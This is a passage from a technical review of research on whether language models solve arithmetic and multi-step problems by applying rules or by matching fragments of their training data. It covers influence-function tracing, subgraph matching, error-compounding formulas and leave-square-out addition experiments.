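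The drops from irrelevant clauses are far too large to be chance. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) offers a different explanation, that many such clauses are ambiguous. Apple had not released its problems, so this replication used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 945 new ones and GPT-5.5 to judge whether each added clause was irrelevant. On the full set, the drops were close to those in the original study. On the 117 problems that passed the check, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 0 to 2 points, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero.

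The replication included the version of GPT-4o that was current in 2024, so better models cannot be the whole reason for the change. The check itself could be the reason, because a language model decided which clauses were ambiguous and may have removed the clauses that confuse language models. When a second model did the check, it kept 36% of the problems instead of 12%, and the drops still disappeared, but human judges would provide a better test. The kiwi problem, at least, seems clear enough to most readers.

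Changed details can also make a familiar method wrong. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) made two kinds of changes to the hardest problems in MATH, a benchmark of American high-school competition problems. The simple changes leave the original method of solution intact, while the hard ones are small edits that make it fail. A model that had memorised a method for each type of problem would pass the first set and fail the second. However, the second set also requires more advanced mathematics, so a lower score on it could reflect either memorisation or the harder mathematics. Wrong answers that matched those given by the original method would be stronger evidence of memorisation.

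### Tracing answers back to documents

The studies so far use a model's accuracy to infer what it learned from its training text. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to identify the documents behind particular answers. They used influence functions, which estimate how an answer would change if a document were removed and the model retrained. Measuring this exactly, by retraining the model for each of millions of documents, would take too much computation.

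Learning from a document pushes the model's weights in some direction. There is also a direction in which the weights would have to move to make a given answer more likely. If the two directions agree, the document supports the answer, and if they are opposed, it counts against it. In symbols,

influence of document *x* ≈ *g*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *d*(*x*),

where *d*(*x*) is the push from the document, *g* is the direction that favours the answer, and *H* corrects for how strongly the rest of the training data resists movement in each direction. Computing *H* exactly is impossible for a model with billions of weights, so the researchers approximated it. As a check, they removed the documents with the most influence from a smaller fine-tuning set and retrained the model. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number at random.

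The researchers ranked 5 million documents from the pretraining data of two models by the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 reasoning questions, which asked for two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, or the solution of a simple equation. They then checked whether the 500 most influential documents for each question contained the answer.

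| | Factual questions | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| 7-billion model | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35-billion model | 30% | 0% |

For reasoning questions, the answer counted as found even if its steps were spread across different documents. The steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions appeared in the 5 million documents, but not among the most influential ones. Text or code showing how to calculate a slope, (*y*₂ − *y*₁) / (*x*₂ − *x*₁), was among the 100 most influential documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, whatever the numbers. This was mostly untrue of questions that looked similar but required no reasoning.

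Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models drew on documents that demonstrate a method and did not retrieve answers. They acknowledge that the models might instead have retrieved answers from rare documents outside the sample of 5 million taken from the training data, but they consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic. The relevance of the top-ranked documents supports their view. But they chose tasks that the models could already do at least 80% of the time, and instructions for calculating a slope are easy to find on the web. The study therefore provides little evidence about what a model does when the method itself is rare, as with a shift of 12.

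The cipher and tracing results are compatible if performance depends mainly on how often a method appears in the training data, rather than how often a particular problem does. A model trained on many explanations of slopes can find the slope for new points, and one trained on plenty of rot-13 can decode new messages. The multiplication results fit this less well, since multiplying by 23 takes the same method as multiplying by 24. However, those results came from GPT-J, a much weaker model that may have memorised many products without learning how to multiply.

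### Practice in people and models

People also do better on what they have practised. McCoy and colleagues cite human studies in which training on a task improved performance on that task more than on a similar new one. They expect people to be less affected than models, because people can more easily apply an abstract method to every version of a task, but they did not test people on their ciphers. Someone who used rot-13 every day would surely decode it faster and with fewer mistakes than a shift of 12, despite fully understanding both.

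If a model does better on the more common of two equally difficult versions of a task, this therefore shows only that it does not apply a single procedure equally well to every version. It may have stored whole answers, but then it should fail on new rot-13 messages, and GPT-4 decoded about half of them. It may have a separate narrow rule for each common version, which would explain why GPT-4 managed shifts of 1 and 3 but not 2. Or it may have a general rule that takes more effort or goes wrong more often in unfamiliar versions, as o1-preview's longer chains of thought suggest. Word counts from training text cannot distinguish these explanations, so researchers have to control what a model sees in training and test whether practice on one version improves its performance on the others.

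## Do models solve multi-step problems by matching fragments of calculations they have seen?

A language model could store pieces of calculations that are larger than a single-digit fact but smaller than a whole solved problem. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) argued that models solve multi-step problems by reusing such pieces from their training data without learning the general procedure that connects them, which is called subgraph matching. They also argued that small errors compound over a long calculation, so models would fail on large problems even if they handled single steps well. These claims need separate evidence because the first is about where a model's steps come from and the second is about how reliably it carries them out.

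### A multiplication as a graph

Dziri and colleagues define a fragment using a computation graph of the whole calculation. Each node is a value, with arrows leading to it from the values used to compute it. Multiplication requires multiplying two digits, adding, taking the last digit, carrying, and writing digits side by side. With these operations, the graph for 7 × 49 has eleven nodes.

| Layer | Value | Produced from |
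|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7, 4 and 9 | The question |
| 1 | 63 | 7 × 9 |
| 1 | 28 | 7 × 4 |
| 2 | 3 | Last digit of 63 |
| 2 | 6 | Carry from 63 |
| 3 | 34 | 28 + 6 |
| 4 | 4 | Last digit of 34 |
| 4 | 3 | Carry from 34 |
| 5 | 343 | The digits 3, 4 and 3 side by side |

A node's layer is the length of the longest path to it from an input. The depth of the graph is its highest layer, here 5, and indicates how many steps have to follow one another. Width is meant to show how many values a solver must keep track of at once. Read literally, its formula takes each node's shortest distance from an input and returns the most common distance, but the definition is meant to give the number of nodes at that distance, here 3. A simpler measure, average parallelism, is the number of nodes divided by the depth, here 11 / 5 = 2.2.

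The full computation of a node is the node together with everything that leads to it. For 63 it is 7, 9 and 63, and for 34 it is 7, 9, 63, 6, 4, 28 and 34. These full computations are the fragments a model might have seen before, and deeper ones are rarer. When each of the 900 three-digit numbers is multiplied by 7, 252 of the calculations contain the fragment that ends in 63, but only nine contain the one that ends in 34, because the three-digit number has to end in 49.

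### Three tasks, inside and outside the training range

One of the three tasks was multiplication, and another was a logic grid, in which the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house and what they own or like. In one example with three houses, Arnold lives in the third, Eric loves basketball, and the tennis and soccer fans are neighbours. The basketball fan must therefore live at one end, and since Arnold lives in the third house, Eric must live in the first. In the graph for this puzzle, each node is a partly filled table.

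The third task was to choose numbers from a list so that their sum is as high as possible and no two of them are neighbours. From 3, 2, 1, 5, 2, the best choice is 3 and 5. Dynamic programming, a method that solves small versions of a problem first and reuses the results, works through the list from the right with the rule

best(*i*) = max(best(*i* + 1), *a*ᵢ + best(*i* + 2), 0),

where *a*ᵢ is the number in place *i* and best(*i*) is the highest sum available from there to the end. In the example, the values from right to left are 2, 5, 5, 7 and 8.

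Without special training, GPT-4 got 59% of products of two three-digit numbers right and ChatGPT got 55%. On all three tasks, accuracy fell to near zero as the problems grew. The models may have just lacked practice, so Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, covering almost every pair of numbers up to three digits by three digits, or four digits by two. The fine-tuned model did very well on new problems of these sizes but failed on larger ones. The other two tasks showed the same pattern. For example, a model trained on lists of up to five numbers failed on lists of six to ten.

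When the researchers trained GPT-3 on scratchpads, a fixed format that spells out every step, it was almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had practised but again failed on larger ones. They also tested whether longer training would help, since some small networks start to generalise long after they have fitted their training data. They spent about $50,000 on 60 passes through the multiplication problems without steps and $40,000 on 40 passes with steps, but accuracy on larger problems did not improve.

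GPT-3 therefore did not learn a procedure that works for numbers of any length. Subgraph matching could explain this, but so could a procedure that works only for the lengths it was trained on, or a failure to keep track of the steps in longer calculations.

### Counting familiar fragments

For more direct evidence, Dziri and colleagues counted how often the full computation of each node in a test problem occurred in the training data. In multiplication and the number-choosing task, these fragments were significantly more common for problems the model got right than for those it got wrong. They concluded that the correct answers may come from pattern matching rather than a general ability to reason.

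This is a correlation, and part of it may come from how they measured it. They count familiar fragments in the graph that the model itself wrote. If the model writes 7 × 9 = 61, no correct training example contains that fragment or any later one that builds on it. Wrong answers would then have fewer familiar fragments even if familiarity had no effect on accuracy.

Difficulty could also explain this result, as it could in Razeghi and colleagues' comparison of frequent and rare numbers. Products with zeros and small digits are easier because they involve fewer carries, and their simple fragments also appear more often in the training data.

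A rule-follower also reuses fragments. The fragment of 7, 9 and 63 is a unit rule, a basic fact that the column method needs, so the rule-based account also predicts familiar fragments of depth 1. The two accounts differ about deeper fragments. If a model knows all the digit products and how to carry, it should not need to have seen the combination that leads to 34. Removing chosen examples from the training data and retraining the model would test this more directly than counting fragments.

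### Right answers from wrong steps

Dziri and colleagues also compared the models' written steps with the correct graph and sorted the mistakes into three kinds. When calculating 7 × 49, a model that writes 7 × 9 = 61 makes a local error, which is a wrong step from correct inputs. If it then takes 1 as the last digit of 61, it makes a propagation error, which is a valid step from a wrong value. If it instead writes 3 as the last digit, it makes a restoration error, which is a wrong step that gives the right value.

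Nearly all nodes in the first layers were correct, but the share of correct nodes fell towards zero in later layers. Propagation errors usually outnumbered local ones. The researchers infer that models memorise single steps but cannot combine them. But one early mistake makes every later value that depends on it wrong, so a model that followed the rules and made only one early mistake would also produce many propagation errors and only one local error.

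Restoration errors are harder to reconcile with following a procedure, and they were common in the logic grids and the number-choosing task. They were rare in multiplication, but another result suggested that the answers there did not depend on the steps. When the model correctly multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit number, a problem size it had not trained on, its written calculation contained at least one error 82.3% of the time.

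Dziri and colleagues suggest that the model had seen many such products with their answers in pretraining, but seldom with the steps. There are 810,000 products of this size, and most are unlikely to appear in ordinary text. Still, the model mostly failed on sizes it had not practised, so the 82.3% is probably based on few correct answers, some of which it could have memorised. The figure may also include harmless deviations, because any step missing from the reference graph counted as wrong. It does show that the written steps are an unreliable record of how this model reached its answers.

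Some digits of a product are easy to guess. To find out which, Dziri and colleagues used relative information gain, the share of the uncertainty about an output *Y* that disappears once an input *X* is known:

RelativeIG(*Y*, *X*) = (*H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*)) / *H*(*Y*),

where *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The last digits of two numbers completely determine the last digit of their product, so the value is 1. The first digits remove about 79% of the uncertainty about the product's first digit. As this predicts, models often got the outer digits right in answers that were wrong overall. Finding the last digit in this way is simply the first step of the column method. Estimating the first digit from the first digits is a real shortcut, because the column method reaches that digit last.

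### What matching alone can achieve

The phrase "pattern matching" is vague enough to fit almost any success or failure. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, give it an exact meaning. Suppose the training data contain these four lines, in which a hidden rule turns the first two words into some intermediate value and combines it with the third:

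| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| cat, moon, tree | 5 |
| lamp, fish, tree | 5 |
| cat, moon, boat | 8 |
| lamp, fish, boat | Not in the data |

"Cat, moon" and "lamp, fish" gave the same result in the one context they share. A learner who concludes that they are interchangeable can fill in 8 on the last line. Two fragments are functionally *k*-equivalent if they share at least *k* contexts in the data and give the same output in every context they share. The coverage of a dataset is the set of inputs reachable from a training example by swapping equivalent fragments. On this definition, pattern matching is generalisation within the coverage.

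Chang and colleagues trained small transformers on tasks of this kind with random lookup tables. Accuracy stayed at chance outside the coverage, but this is weak evidence about the models because nobody can guess an entry of a random table that can't be inferred from the data. Inside the coverage, the models needed more examples than the minimum that provided evidence for every answer. When there were 50 different tokens, 5,000 examples were enough to give every test question at least one shared context, but the models needed about 20,000 to answer them all correctly. They learned questions with more shared contexts sooner and more reliably.

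They also proved that, for a two-step task with *n* tokens, the number of examples a learner of this kind needs grows roughly as *n* to the power 2.5 − 0.5/*k*. The measured exponent was 2.26 and stayed the same when the model grew from 68 million to 1.5 billion weights. Three-step tasks had an exponent of 2.58, which fell to 1.76 when the models learned to write out the intermediate values. Doubling the number of tokens therefore multiplied the data needed for three-step tasks by about six without written steps and by about 3.4 with them.

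Matching worked badly when one input affected the answer along two paths. If the second word affects both the intermediate value and the final step, two fragments with the same intermediate value are interchangeable only if they also share that word. Models trained on nearly every possible combination still did not generalise fully, and written steps helped only partly. Long multiplication often reuses inputs in this way. In 7 × 49, for example, the 7 is used to calculate both 63 (7 × 9) and 28 (7 × 4).

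But arithmetic also has regularities that random tables lack, and Chang and colleagues name two that could let a learner generalise beyond the coverage. One is a property of the operation itself, such as *a* × *b* = *b* × *a*, and the other is the repetition of the same operation in different places, such as carrying in every column. A model that uses these regularities needs far fewer examples than their formula implies, so the formula describes a pure matcher and a real model may do better. The formula also concerns new data within one fixed task, which *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) distinguishes from generalisation to new tasks that combine familiar operations.

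### Combining fragments that never appeared together

Yin and Wang (2025), in *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?*, tested whether a model can join fragments it has only seen apart. They invented chains of letters in which the value of one letter determines the value of the next. For example, if B is always A plus 1, then A = 100 gives B = 101. The training data contained short pieces of these chains, mixed with unrelated letters, but never a complete chain. In the test, the model had to write out the whole chain.

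Without examples in the prompt, small transformers almost never named the right letters in the right order, although they nearly always calculated a letter's value correctly when given the earlier steps. One worked example of the full chain, with different numbers, greatly improved the order and, with it, the whole answer. This ability emerged when the pieces in training were at least about 0.3 times as long as the full chain, and it required at least two layers with two attention heads each.

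These models did not need to have seen the particular combination they were asked for, which counts against the strictest version of subgraph matching. However, they copied the order of the steps from the prompt rather than working it out themselves, and each step was a familiar one that only added or subtracted a fixed number.

### Teaching a small model to multiply

The clearest evidence that a transformer can do more than match familiar fragments of calculations comes from multiplication. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) first trained GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 117 million weights, to write out the intermediate steps. For 12 × 34, these are 48 and 360. The digits are reversed because that makes them easier to predict, so the model writes "8 4 + 0 6 3" and then the answer "8 0 4". The next stage of training removes the first symbol of the steps,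 the 8, the stage after that also removes the 4, and so on. After six stages, no steps are left and the model has to produce 408 directly from the question.

The table shows accuracy in per cent for numbers of equal length. GPT-4 was not fine-tuned but had five examples in its prompt.

| | 4 digits | 5 digits | 7 digits | 9 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, trained on answers only | 29 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
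| GPT-2 Small, writing all steps | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-2 Small, steps gradually removed | 100 | 95 | 95 | 99 |
| GPT-4, answering directly | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4, writing steps | 77 | 44 | 3 | 0 |

Multi-step fragments seen in training cannot explain the 99% accuracy on nine-digit numbers. Each such calculation includes multiplying a nine-digit number by a single digit, and there are about nine billion possible products of this kind. The 808,000 training examples contain at most 7.3 million of them, fewer than one in a thousand. The model must have built most of these partial results, or whatever it used in their place, from much smaller pieces.

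The experiment does not test one of Dziri and colleagues' findings, because the test problems were the same length as the training problems. A model trained on nine-digit multiplication may do it well and still fail with ten-digit numbers. The method also reached a limit at eleven digits, where GPT-2 Small still needed some of the written steps.

Why does training on answers alone work so badly? Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, studied this with two-layer transformers and four-digit numbers. Number the digits of the two factors from the right, starting at 0, and call them *a*₀, *a*₁ and so on, and *b*₀, *b*₁ and so on. The running total for position *k* is

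*ĉ*ₖ = (sum of all *a*ᵢ × *b*ⱼ with *i* + *j* = *k*) + carry from position *k* − 1.

Its last digit is a digit of the answer, and the rest is the next carry. For 12 × 34:

| Position | Digit products | Carry in | Running total | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, the fourth digit from the right of the answer depends on ten digit products. A model trained only on answers quickly learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, and later the third from the right. It never learned the other four. It got about 81% of digits right but only about 1% of whole answers, and a model with twelve layers did no better.

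The same small architecture reached 100% when Bai and colleagues gradually removed the steps, as Deng and colleagues had done. In this model, each attention head in the first layer picked out one digit from each factor and stored information about the pair, and the second layer collected the pairs needed for the next digit of the answer. A model trained on answers alone also reached 99% when Bai and colleagues added a second training goal, predicting the running total at each position. So the architecture could represent the calculation, but ordinary training lacked a signal that led to it. Training on answers alone can work much better in other conditions. Deng and colleagues list a model with two billion weights that got 95% of four-digit products right without written steps.

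*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes that multiplication is hard because distant digits depend on each other. If the digit products are arranged in a two-dimensional grid, each step needs only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters can do the multiplication. This suggests that some of the difficulty comes from writing the problem as a line of text. Language models read text that way, so they still face this difficulty.

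### How errors multiply

The second argument in *Faith and Fate* does not depend on where the steps come from. Suppose a calculation consists of *n* independent parts and the model gets each one wrong with probability *ε*. The chance that all of them are right is (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰ or about 37% for 100 parts, and less than 1% for 500. Wrong parts sometimes combine into a right answer by luck. If this happens with probability at most *c*, then

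P(success) ≤ (1 − *ε*)ⁿ + *c* × (1 − (1 − *ε*)ⁿ).

The paper's informal statement of this result mistakenly describes the probability of an error as decreasing exponentially with *n*. The proof shows that the probability of success decreases.

In other tasks each step works on the result of the last one. Let *s*ₙ be the chance of having the right value after *n* steps. The value is right if it was right before and the model made no error, or if it was wrong before and the model recovered. If the chance of recovering at any step is at most *c*,

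*s*ₙ ≤ (1 − *ε*) × *s*ₙ₋₁ + *c* × (1 − *s*ₙ₋₁).

Over many steps, the upper limit on success approaches *c* / (*c* + *ε*). The table gives this limit for an error rate of 1% per step.

| Chance of recovery per step | Limit after 100 steps | Limit in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0 |
| 0.1% | 39% | 9% |
| 1% | 57% | 50% |
| 9% | 90% | 90% |

The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on recovery. Dziri and colleagues assume that recovery is much rarer than error, because a wrong input will seldom lead to the right output by chance. That is reasonable for a model that never checks its work. But a model that does can recover by correcting its mistakes, and by the same formula even modest success at this would keep long calculations reliable. The argument also applies to a person who knows the rule perfectly but makes a mistake in one step out of a hundred, so a decline in accuracy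 with length is not evidence that a model is matching fragments.

### Longer calculations by later models

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula around. If a model gets each step right with probability *p* and never corrects itself, the number of steps it can complete with success rate *s* is

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

This gives an even chance of completing 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, and 693 steps at 99.9%. A gain of less than one percentage point per step therefore makes the feasible task about ten times longer.

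Their test removed the need to plan. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired common words with numbers, and the model had to look up words and keep a running sum of their numbers. Most models did the first step almost perfectly. Among those that answered without a chain of thought, the 32-billion-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen3 did best, but its accuracy still fell below 50% within 15 rounds.

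Models, including larger ones, made more mistakes in later rounds when Sinha and colleagues planted wrong answers in the record of earlier rounds. Their errors were therefore not independent, and the simple formula overestimated their performance. Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason at length were unaffected, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

They also measured how many numbers a model could add in one go with at least 80% accuracy. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 and other large models could add no more than six. With one, Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If GPT-5's errors had been independent and it could not correct them, it would have needed an error rate below about one in 10,000 steps. Matching deep fragments of familiar calculations can't easily explain sums this long, because the dictionary and the list of words were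 newly generated. But the parts of the sum can be done in any order, and a chain in which every step depends on the previous one would be a harder test.

On other repetitive tasks, accuracy still collapsed beyond a certain length. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, had models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro shift letters along an alphabet, add long numbers and multiply strings of symbols from quantum physics, without tools. In all 19 combinations of model and task, accuracy fell faster than independent errors would predict. It stayed high for short problems and then dropped steeply, at lengths between 7 and 344 depending on the case. One formula that fits is

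P(success) = exp(−*β* × *N* × *α*ᴺ⁻¹),

where *N* is the length, *β* the basic error rate and *α* the factor by which each extra step raises the error rate of all the others. With *α* = 1, errors are independent. With *β* = 0.001 and *α* = 1.05, success at length 50 is 58% and not 95%, and at length 100 it is practically zero. Several other curves fit about equally well, so the steep drop is better established than its cause.

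*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) makes the opposite objection to the simple formula. It argues that in most text only a few tokens decide whether the answer is right, so the number of chances to fail grows much more slowly than the length of the text. The two positions are compatible, because every symbol matters when a model shifts 300 letters, but few do in an essay. The risk may be uneven even in step-by-step puzzles. *LEAD* (2026) reports that when the prompt gave the strategy for solving long puzzles, errors were concentrated on a few hard steps.

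Models also fail by leaving steps out. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) measured the share of answers that carried out exactly the prescribed number of steps. When procedures grew from 5 steps to 95, that share fell by 57 percentage points in the worst-affected model and by only 7 in one of the most stable. Most answers with the wrong number of steps had too few. Neither subgraph matching nor the multiplication of small errors describes this well, because the model never attempted the missing steps.

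Some small models still recover poorly from their mistakes. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 repaired about 19% of its wrong steps in long tool-use tasks. That is far above the negligible rate that the proofs assume, but too low for a model to finish long tasks reliably.

Errors can also be corrected from outside. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had language models solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. A program asked for one move at a time, in a fresh prompt with only the information needed for that move, and repeated the request until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If a model is right with probability *p* and there is only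 one competing wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ).

With *p* = 0.99, a lead of three votes gives about one error in a million moves, and so a 34% chance of finishing the puzzle without one. A lead of four raises this chance to 99%. The system made no errors, and relatively small models without long reasoning were good enough. But the program had divided the task into steps and passed the position from one to the next, so the models only had to apply the rule for a single move. The result shows that a long calculation can succeed even when its steps are unreliable, but it is not evidence that a model can put the steps together by itself.

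## Does arithmetic depend on nearby training examples, and can a model be taught the rule instead?

Hu and colleagues tested whether models doing simple arithmetic depend on particular training examples by removing those examples, which is a more direct test than counting familiar fragments. Small models failed on sums that were far from any training example, although they had enough data to learn the rule. Larger pretrained models did much better, but their results are harder to interpret.

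### A square cut out of the addition table

The experiment used five tasks, each with two input numbers, *a* and *b*.

| Task | Range of inputs | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0 to 99 | *a* + *b* |
| Modular addition | 0 to 112 | Remainder when *a* + *b* is divided by 113 |
| Base-9 addition | 0 to 99, written in base 9 | *a* + *b*, written in base 9 |
| Linear regression | 0 to 99 | *a* + 2*b* + 3 |
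| Chickens and rabbits | *b* heads (up to 99) and *a* legs | (*a* − 2*b*) / 2 rabbits, (4*b* − *a*) / 2 chickens |

The last task is a school word problem. For example, if a farm's rabbits and chickens have 10 heads and 28 legs in total, there are 4 rabbits and 6 chickens.

All 10,000 addition problems can be laid out in a grid, with *a* along one side and *b* along the other. The leave-square-out test removes a block from this grid, such as all pairs in which both numbers are from 40 to 60. This block contains 21 × 21 = 441 pairs, so about 96% of the grid remains for training. Every number in the block still occurs in the training data, in sums such as 50 + 12 and 7 + 50.

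Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the small version of GPT-2 on the remaining pairs. For comparison, they trained it on a random 70% of the grid, and it got all the other pairs right. With the square removed, it had more training data but did worse. It solved the missing sums near the edge of the square but failed on those in the middle, such as 50 + 50, which is 11 places from the nearest training example.

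Holes appeared in all five tasks and wherever the researchers placed the square, and also when GPT-2 learned base-9 addition without pretraining. Removing the square from the training data makes numbers from 40 to 60 slightly less frequent, so the researchers repeated some examples to even out the frequencies, but the hole remained. Holes appeared even in modular addition with a type of small transformer that, according to other researchers, learns a general algorithm for this task.

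GPT-2 got every missing sum right when the square was only 10 wide, and its accuracy fell as the square grew. Hu and colleagues explain that every missing sum in a small square still has close neighbours in the training data. But the size of the square also determines which digit combinations appear in training. The larger square removes every sum of two numbers in the forties, so the model is never trained on 4 + 4 in the tens column. The smaller square, which runs from 45 to 55, leaves sums such as 41 + 42 in the training data. However, the model still answered correctly near the edge of the larger square, where sums such as 41 + 41 also need 4 + 4 in the tens column, and this supports the explanation by neighbours.

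The hole in the middle of the square remained when the researchers extended the range of numbers to 500, which made the grid 25 times larger. However, they enlarged the square in proportion, so this does not show whether more data would help if the square stayed the same size. GPT-2 Medium, which is almost three times as large as GPT-2, generally did better on squares at least 20 wide, but it also had holes.

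Relying on nearby training examples is different from storing every answer separately. *Arithmetic with Language Models* (2023) describes a control experiment in which a small transformer had to learn random answers to its questions. After 1,000 passes through the data, it had learned only 87.8% of them, while real addition and multiplication took far fewer passes. The paper infers that the model must have found a way to compute the real answers. The result rules out a simple lookup table, but a model could also learn real arithmetic faster because neighbouring sums have neighbouring answers, a regularity that random answers lack.

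### When the holes become triangles

Writing out the steps should make a model less dependent on neighbouring sums, because it splits every two-digit addition into two single-digit ones. Hu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on a scratchpad in which each step adds two digits and the carry. This greatly improved accuracy on squares at least 20 wide. The remaining errors formed triangles. Two sums from the square between 40 and 60 illustrate why.

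| | 42 + 43 | 47 + 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Units column | 2 + 3 + 0 = 5: write 5, carry 0 | 7 + 8 + 0 = 15: write 5, carry 1 |
| Tens column | 4 + 4 + 0 = 8 | 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 |
| Is the second step in the training data? | Yes, in the units column of sums such as 14 + 24 | No |
| Result | Right | Wrong |

The step 4 + 4 + 1 can't occur in the units column, because nothing carries into it. In the tens column it occurs only when both numbers are in the forties, and all those sums are in the removed square. A second, larger triangle contained sums such as 57 + 58, which needs 5 + 5 + 1. Hu and colleagues conclude that the model succeeded when every step of a sum had appeared in training and failed otherwise. This agrees with subgraph matching.

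How much this counts against rule-following depends on what the rule is. A model that memorises each step together with its carry needs 200 facts: 100 pairs of digits, each with and without a carry. By Hu and colleagues' definition, a model with such a small table of unit rules is following a rule. The square happens to remove four of these facts (4 + 4 + 1, 4 + 5 + 1, 5 + 4 + 1 and 5 + 5 + 1), and lacking them doesn't count against a model that could not have memorised them. But the model could have worked them out from its training data, which included 4 + 4 = 8 and showed a carry adding 1 to the total for the other 96 pairs of digits. It apparently had not learned "add the carry" as an operation that applies to any pair.

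Missing steps do not explain every error. The models with a scratchpad did worse than those that answered directly in the square from 45 to 55, even though every step needed there still occurs in training (44 + 48, for example, contains 4 + 4 + 1).

### Similar examples in the prompt

GPT-3.5 also depended on similar examples in the prompt. Hu and colleagues gave it three-digit sums in base 9, each with five examples that differed from the question in one digit and five random ones, all with written steps. The similar examples contributed more than the random ones in all 14 problems they studied.

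They read this as a sign that GPT-3.5 takes shortcuts from similar cases instead of extracting the rule. But similar examples would also help a model that could add in columns but had not learned the base-9 facts. An example that differs in one digit shares most of its columns with the question, so its written steps contain most of the facts the question requires. The 14 problems may also not be typical, because the examples had raised accuracy on them by more than 80%.

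### Do the holes appear in larger pretrained models?

Using a larger model was not enough to remove the holes. Hu and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-2-7B, which has about 50 times as many weights as GPT-2, on base-9 addition from scratch. It got 92% of the test sums right when the training data were a random selection, and 30.2% when the training data came from outside the square. With a larger range of numbers, it reached 100% on the random selection but still failed in much of the square. Some of its errors were systematic. For example, it correctly gave 788 for 400 + 388 in base 9, but gave 500 instead of 800 for 400 + 400.

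Pretraining made a much bigger difference. When the researchers fine-tuned the pretrained Llama-2-7B on the same task, it showed no clear hole. Its errors lay along diagonals of the grid, each containing pairs with the same sum, and these diagonals ran through both the training region and the removed square. By the researchers' own test, this looks like rule-based reasoning, but they declined to count this model as a rule-follower.

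The researchers could not rule out that the model depended on examples outside the square or that pretraining had helped it. Its accuracy also fell on longer sums, from 91.9% with four digits to 74.1% with five and 51.5% with six. If the errors in each column were independent, the four-digit score would imply about 90% for five digits and 88% for six. The actual drop was much steeper, so occasional slips do not explain it.

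To reduce the influence of pretraining, Hu and colleagues replaced the base-9 digits 0 to 8 with the letters A to I, so that 1 + 8 = 10 became B + I = BA. The rule is the same, but the model is unlikely to have seen sums in this form. It learned the training examples almost perfectly, but the hole came back. Pretraining had therefore given the model something useful for sums in ordinary digits that it could not apply to letters. The experiment does not show whether this was a memory of sums, a sense of how large numbers are, or a procedure tied to digits.

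The results for GPT-3.5 fit Hu and colleagues' conclusion less well than the researchers suggest. They fine-tuned the model on base-9 sums of numbers below 700, leaving out a square 300 wide, or 18.5% of the grid of possible sums. It got 97.5% of the sums in the square right, compared with almost 100% when the training data were a random selection. The researchers take the concentration of errors in one small area as evidence of case-based reasoning, and suggest that stronger models can use more distant cases. But 97.5% accuracy in such a large gap is much closer to what they predict for rule-based reasoning. If any success inside the square can be attributed to more distant cases, the test can no longer show that a model follows a rule.

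The holes are therefore well established for small models and for models without pretraining, and at least one moderately sized pretrained model had them when the notation was unfamiliar. These results do not show that a large pretrained model needs nearby examples to add ordinary numbers. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly studied models fine-tuned for one task, not how pretrained models reason.

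### A missing rule entry that neighbours get wrong

In ordinary addition, a model can often guess a missing answer from nearby examples, because the sum changes by one when an input does. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, designed a task in which guessing from nearby examples always gives the wrong answer. The task uses a row of cells, each 0 or 1. A cell's next value is 1 if that cell and the cells on either side contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Of the eight possible patterns of three cells, 111 gives 1, while the three that differ from it in one cell (110, 101 and 011) all give 0.

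Gray trained two-layer transformers to predict four consecutive steps, but gave them no feedback on their predictions for one of the eight patterns. Methods that judge by similarity got this pattern wrong every time, while the transformers got it right in 8 of 80 training runs after 50 passes through the data. With 220 passes, 47 of 60 runs succeeded on patterns that the transformers had got wrong at first.

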